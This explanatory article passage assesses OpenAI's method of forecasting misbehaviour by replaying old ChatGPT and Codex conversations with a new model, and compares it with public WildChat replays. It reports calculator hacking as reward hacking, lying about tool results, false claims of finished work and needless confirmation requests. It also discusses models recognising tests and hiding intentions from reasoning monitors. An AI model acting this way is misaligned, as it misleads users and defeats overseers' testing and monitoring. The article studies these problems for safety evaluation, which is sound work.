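5. After release, apply the same instructions to the new model's live replies and compare the two rates.

Williams and colleagues write r(X → Y) for the rate of some misbehaviour when model X replies to prefixes from model Y's conversations, and r(X) for the rate once X is live. Because GPT-5.4 followed GPT-5.2, its forecast rate is r(5.4 → 5.2), to be compared with r(5.4).

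For hateful content, r(5.4 → 5.2) was 25.1 per 100,000 replies and r(5.4) turned out to be 39.0. The team measures the error as a factor that treats forecasts that are too high and too low alike:

error = max(forecast ÷ observed, observed ÷ forecast) = max(0.64, 1.55) = 1.55

A perfect forecast has an error score of 1. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have given a forecast of 17.9, with an error score of about 2.2. The simulation correctly predicted that hateful content would become more common, but the increase it predicted was about a third of the actual increase.

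The team adds half a failure to each count before calculating the error, because a sample with no failures would otherwise cause a division by zero and make the error infinite.

### Twenty forecasts for GPT-5.4

The team tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involve content that OpenAI restricts, such as harassment or help with violence. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task. The list omits sycophancy, despite OpenAI's experience with GPT-4o, but the audit in the third step might detect it.

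Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. The first uses Challenging Prompts, a set of tests that OpenAI builds from real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and reports in its safety documents. These tests cover only nine kinds of restricted content. The second uses the previous model's live rates as the forecast for the new one.

The simulation did well at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across three releases (GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4), there were 13 cases in which the live rate of one of the nine kinds of content changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation got the direction right in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 cases were from GPT-5.4. The simulation got all four right, and Challenging Prompts got two.

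Three of the six wrong predictions from Challenging Prompts concern extremist content. The test found no extremist replies from any model, so it predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong each time. Without extremism, the simulation scores 9 out of 10 and Challenging Prompts 7 out of 10, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Still, a test that records zero for every model can't help with forecasting, and the random sample did pick up some extremist replies.

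Forecasting the rate is harder. The median error across all the forecasts for the three releases was 1.5×, so a typical forecast for a behaviour that occurs 10 times in 100,000 replies would be about 15 or 6.7. For GPT-5.4, the published rates give a median error of about 1.5× both for the simulation and for assuming no change. The strong correlation between forecast and observed rates (0.91 on a logarithmic scale) is less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others and any forecast that roughly separates the common behaviours from the rare ones will correlate well.

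The two forecasts failed in different places, as these six behaviours show. The rates are per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, live | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, live | Error of simulation | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.0× | 3.2× |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 | 1.3× | 2.6× |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6× | 2.2× |
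| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0× | 2.5× |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5× | 1.2× |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 21× | 3.2× |

The method's best result is its forecast for lying about tools, which means misstating or inventing what a tool returned. The rate more than tripled between the two models, and the simulation predicted the increase almost exactly. It also predicted that fabricated facts would become half as common, but they became slightly more common.

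The team had planned to judge each method by how probable its forecasts made the observed number of failures. On this measure, the simulation did better than the assumption of no change for 11 of the 20 behaviours but slightly worse on average, mostly because of its forecasts for fabricated facts and calculator hacking. If the two methods were equally good, chance would produce a result at least this favourable to the simulation about 66% of the time (p = 0.66), so the study provides no evidence that the simulation is better overall than assuming no change.

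OpenAI argues that large changes matter most. The simulation was more accurate than a forecast of no change for eight of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least 1.5×, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Looking only at the first group favours the simulation, because the no-change forecast is guaranteed to be wrong by at least 1.5× for every behaviour in it. A lab also can't tell before release which behaviours will belong to that group.

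The errors also tend to be in the more dangerous direction, making the model look safer than it is. All nine of the largest errors for GPT-5.4 were underestimates.

### When the team made its forecasts

Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts on March 6, 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. On April 21 they first looked at the live results, which covered two weeks in March.

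The team therefore made the revised forecasts after release, but without seeing the results. They are a fair test of the method as long as nothing the team had heard about GPT-5.4 in those six weeks influenced the changes. But OpenAI didn't have the revised forecasts when it decided to release the model.

After seeing the results, the team found two mistakes in the comparison. One had made the forecasts from Challenging Prompts worse than they should have been. The other was a typing error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both had favoured the simulation. The p-values changed considerably from one stage to the next:

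| Stage | Simulation against no change | Simulation against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts made before release | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| Forecasts of April 20 | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Same forecasts, mistakes corrected | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The forecasts made before release were not significantly better than either alternative at the usual 0.05 level. The final result against Challenging Prompts just meets that threshold, but the team warns against treating it as confirmation because they made the correction after seeing the results. They deserve credit for publishing all three stages, since the middle one looks much better than the last.

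### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking, the behaviour with the worst forecast, is also the method's main new discovery. The model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic and behaves as though it had searched for information. OpenAI classes this as reward hacking, in which a model learns to score well in training without doing what the score was meant to encourage.

Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and is the only significant new misbehaviour that the team knows of in ChatGPT traffic over the period. When the team later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations from the original GPT-5, its automated audit found the problem. OpenAI could therefore have found it before release, without anyone thinking to write a test for it. GPT-5.1 produced the behaviour in its own replies, so the old conversations didn't need to contain it.

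This is encouraging, but the team already knew what GPT-5.1 had done, and calculator hacking was unusually common. Williams and colleagues call it limited evidence that the audit can find new problems. An audit of about 700,000 live GPT-5.4 conversations then found no new kind of misbehaviour. The team concluded that any new kind occurred at most about once in 35,000 conversations. At that rate, the sample would contain about 20 cases, and almost certainly at least ten. The conclusion assumes that the audit catches any problem that appears at least ten times. This may be true of something as odd as calculator hacking, but it is harder to believe of a subtle form of deception.

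For GPT-5.4, the simulation predicted that calculator hacking would fall from 11.0 to 1.7 per 100,000 replies. Instead, it more than tripled to 35.2. Chance in sampling can't explain a miss that large. In 200,000 replies, the predicted rate would produce three or four cases and the actual rate about 70. Something about the simulation must have suppressed the behaviour.

### Separating the environment from the conversations

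A forecast can fail because the simulated environment differs from the live product, or because people talk to the new model about different things than they did to the old one. To tell these apart, Williams and colleagues ran another simulation after release, in which GPT-5.4 replied to prefixes from its own live conversations. This gives r(5.4 → 5.4), and the ratio between the live rate and the forecast then splits into two parts:

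r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2) = [r(5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) ÷ r(5.4 → 5.2)]

The ratio in the first bracket measures the effect of changing only the environment, and the ratio in the second measures the effect of changing only the mix of conversations. These two ratios correspond to the configuration effect and the usage effect, except that they multiply instead of adding.

The two can offset each other. In an invented example, the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the second simulation gives 30 and the live rate is 15. The change in conversations tripled the rate and the environment halved it, so the total error is only 1.5×. A lab that looked only at the total would think its simulation was accurate.

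For GPT-5.4, the largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated environment and the live product. With a perfect simulation, the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5× instead of 21×. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from what serves ChatGPT's users, and says it has since fixed this. The published forecasts don't show how much the fix helped. Tools may be harder to simulate accurately, because a browser or file system can return something different on a second attempt.

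OpenAI needs GPT-5.4's live conversations to calculate this split, so it can't use it to correct the forecast in advance. But it can check the environment before release by replaying GPT-5.2 on GPT-5.2's own conversations and comparing the result with GPT-5.2's live rate. For harassment, that replay gave 37.6 per 100,000, while the live rate was 56.0. The forecast for GPT-5.4 was 36.5, and the live rate was 63.4. Multiplying the forecast by the ratio of GPT-5.2's live rate to its replay rate would have given 54.4 and reduced the error from 1.7× to 1.2×.

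This correction reduces the median error from about 1.5× to about 1.25× across all nine kinds of content with published figures, though it makes roughly as many forecasts worse as better. Nine cases chosen after the fact don't prove that the correction works, but they suggest why the simulation predicts direction better than size. If the environment lowers both models' rates by the same proportion, the comparison between them is still correct.

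The age of the conversations also matters. The team drew its GPT-5.2 prefixes from about seven weeks of conversations ending on January 31, more than a month before GPT-5.4 came out, and later concluded that the most recent conversations might have been better. It found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour changed more from week to week under one model than from one model to the next, although the largest changes came between models. OpenAI's own updates to the system prompt may have caused some of the weekly variation. A forecast made for one system prompt can become out of date even if the model stays the same, as xAI's experience with Grok shows in a more extreme form.

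### Replaying employees' Codex sessions

A ChatGPT conversation is fairly easy to replay because most of what the model needs is in the text. A coding agent's session is harder to replay because it may include hundreds of tool calls, which depend on files, networks and services that have since changed. Giving an unreleased model live tools would make the replay more realistic but could cause the leaks or damage that the test is supposed to predict.

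Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model, GPT-5.4, play the part of the tools. When the agent ran a command, this simulator wrote the response that the real tool would probably have given. The team gave the simulator four aids:

- the original session, so that a repeated command could get the same result, including any temporary failure
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, on which the simulator could run commands that needed no network
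- a searchable collection of tool responses from other sessions
- read-only access to some network services

To measure realism, the team showed GPT-5.4 the start of a session followed by two endings in random order, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

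The team improved the simulator against this judge over eight rounds, while also improving the judge, so the score may somewhat overstate the simulator's realism. A different judge might detect signs of simulation that GPT-5.4 misses, particularly since GPT-5.4 also wrote the simulated tool responses. As a more direct test, the team replayed GPT-5.4's own sessions with GPT-5.4. The rates of misbehaviour were close to the original rates, and the differences were just about within the margin of error.

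The team used GPT-5.5 to replay about 120,000 sessions that OpenAI employees had run with GPT-5.4, before staff started using the new model. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more in most categories. Williams and colleagues don't report whether it did, so this part of the work shows that the replay was realistic for GPT-5.4 but doesn't show that the forecast for GPT-5.5 was right.

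Every session came from an employee, so this is a forecast of internal use, or R(internal, internal) in the earlier notation. That suited OpenAI's purpose, which was to assess the risk of letting its own staff use GPT-5.5. But employees run more agents at once than customers do and rely more on shared skills, and better tool simulation wouldn't remove those differences. To forecast public behaviour, OpenAI would have to replay customers' sessions with the code they were working on. It had complete code for only some of its employees' sessions, and customers would presumably be less willing to share theirs. The main study left out Codex traffic, so OpenAI's published results contain no tested forecast of how a coding agent behaves in public.

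### WildChat, a public substitute

Outsiders can't run the simulation on ChatGPT's private conversations. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) examines whether a public collection, WildChat, could be used instead. WildChat contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, which users agreed to share in return for free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

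The main study replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations with each of three GPT-5 models. The average error was 2.44×, compared with 1.75× for recent ChatGPT conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate of a given misbehaviour 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. These predictions are weak but useful, especially to outside researchers. OpenAI can always use the previous model's live rates instead, but outside researchers usually don't have them.

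In a slightly larger comparison with five models, Sheahan and Carroll found that 95% of the WildChat estimates were within a factor of about 11 of the live rate. If the estimate was 10 per 100,000, the live rate could therefore be one or 100 per 100,000. WildChat did reproduce calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the live rate, even though the WildChat conversations took place long before the behaviour existed.

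WildChat did much worse on six behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or falsely promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report errors about 37 times as large as for the other behaviours. This is hard to reconcile with the average error of 3.6× they report for all eight misalignment categories, including these six. An error can't be smaller than 1×, so errors 37 times as large must average at least 37×. The two figures probably come from different kinds of average, with a few extreme misses dominating the larger one. Either way, WildChat looks unreliable for these behaviours. About two thirds of the sampled conversations contain at most two user messages and 3% are only a greeting, so they have little in common with an hour of work by a coding agent.

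Outsiders also can't usually see a model's private reasoning, which OpenAI's graders use to judge whether a model meant to mislead. When the graders didn't have it in the main study, the average error for misalignment rose from 2.5× to 3.1×, a difference that could be due to chance. But in Sheahan and Carroll's comparison, the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled without the reasoning, which can help graders tell whether the model had any doubts to hide.

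WildChat also lets researchers compare different companies' models on the same conversations. Sheahan and Carroll ran 10,000 prompts through 15 models from four labs and used GPT-5.4 as the judge to flag replies as misaligned. For the 11 models that Anthropic's automated auditing tool Petri had also scored, the two rankings put 53 of 55 pairs in the same order. This agreement doesn't show that either test predicts live behaviour, because nobody compared the other labs' results with their private traffic. Sheahan and Carroll also suspect that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI models. They repeated the ranking with o3 as the judge and got almost the same order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the bias.

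The main WildChat comparison used OpenAI's full set of safety systems. A researcher who sends the same prompts through a public API may test a different configuration, as the researchers who asked models about elections did. In that case, the published error rates apply only if the two configurations behave alike.

### Whether the model can tell that it is being tested

Another advantage of forecasting from real conversations is that they look less like a test than ordinary test prompts do. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, the lab will underestimate how often it misbehaves in public. Williams and colleagues measured evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2 in three ways.

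First, OpenAI gave a separate copy of GPT-5.2 a complete transcript and asked whether it came from real use or a test. Second, a monitor checked the model's reasoning for statements that its alignment was being tested. Third, another monitor looked for metagaming, which OpenAI defines as reasoning about feedback or oversight outside the scenario's story. A model that follows an instruction because a hidden check might catch it disobeying is metagaming, whether or not it thinks it is in a test.

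| | Live traffic | Simulated traffic | Tests for scheming | Tests for reward hacking | Tests of ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classified as a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | 99.99% | 100% | 99–100% |
| Reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 26.8% | 1.2% | 0% |
| Reasoning shows metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 61.9% | 76.0% | 0.8–29.1% |

GPT-5.2 could recognise nearly every traditional test, often from obvious signs such as an exam-style question or a request for a file called solution.py. It mistook about 1 in 19 live conversations for tests, mostly when users were trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. It judged simulated conversations to be tests at almost exactly the same rate.

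This is good evidence that the simulation removes the usual signs of a test, but it doesn't show that a model could never detect the simulation. The classifier had to choose between real use and a test, and a simulated conversation is mostly real use. A stricter check would compare real and simulated replies side by side, as the team did for Codex. In that comparison, the judge could easily spot a simulation without the four aids.

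A model can also recognise a test without acting differently in it. GPT-5.2 classified nearly all its transcripts from a mathematics competition as tests, but its reasoning showed metagaming in only 1.5% of them. There is little reason to answer a mathematics question differently because it is a test. Metagaming is more worrying in the tests for scheming, where a monitor rated its influence on the model's decisions at an average of 50.5 on a scale from 0 to 100, compared with 0.05 in simulated traffic. The team didn't measure how much this influence changed the rate of misbehaviour.

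The second and third measures miss any awareness that the model doesn't write down. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, an overview by a policy institute, cites British government tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed its awareness in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified evaluations less often (72%) but disclosed its awareness more often (11%).

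OpenAI had a similar problem with o3. In a test of whether the model would falsify records, metagaming fell from 54.9% to 2.7% between an intermediate version and the released one. The researchers couldn't tell whether the model had stopped reasoning about oversight or just stopped writing it down.

The AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that, in its pre-release tests, several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Anthropic looked for evaluation awareness in the internal workings of Claude Mythos 5.2 and found signs that it had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts from automated audits. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that estimate, a lab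 can't correct its test results for evaluation awareness, so testing with conversations that don't look like tests becomes more useful.

### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI says it can't expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. At that rate, a simulation of 200,000 messages has only a 63% chance of including at least one case. The most serious failures may be much rarer, so OpenAI still red-teams its models and runs tests aimed at particular dangers.

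Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose a lab can identify the riskiest 1% of conversations and draws half of a 200,000-conversation sample from them. The sample then contains 100,000 risky conversations instead of 2,000, and each counts for one fiftieth as much in the final estimate. This works only if the lab knows which conversations are risky. Failures in conversations it didn't identify as risky become harder to find, because those conversations now make up half the sample instead of 99%.

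Old conversations also can't show how people will use something new. If the next model can operate a user's bank account, no earlier prefix contains a request to move money, so a larger sample won't help. The team found that the mix of conversations changed only modestly between GPT-5 models, but it warns against assuming the same when a model gains new abilities or tools. A lab could write conversations for the new tool, which means guessing what the public will do, or give it to a small group of users first, which means learning from the public's experience.

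The simulation covers only the next reply. The earlier replies come from the old model, so any tone or mistakes the new model picks up from them are the old model's rather than its own. Simulating several turns added little in early experiments, but if most conversations are short, an average over all of them tells us little about the very long ones that caused trouble for Bing and ChatGPT.

Privacy limits which conversations OpenAI can use. The study included only users who let the company use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, which people may choose for their most sensitive questions, and all business and API traffic. For technical reasons, it also left out conversations with attached files. The forecasts and the live rates both come from this narrower set of conversations, so the accuracy OpenAI reports applies only to that set. Outsiders can't check the results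 because they can't see the conversations.

Finally, the forecasts depend on the graders. The same GPT-5 graders score the simulated and live replies, so any misbehaviour they consistently overlook will be missing from both the forecast and the observed rate. To detect deception, they rely on the model's written reasoning to reveal what it intended. If a future model learns to keep its intentions out of that reasoning, the forecast and the observed rate will both fall, and the forecast will look as accurate as before.
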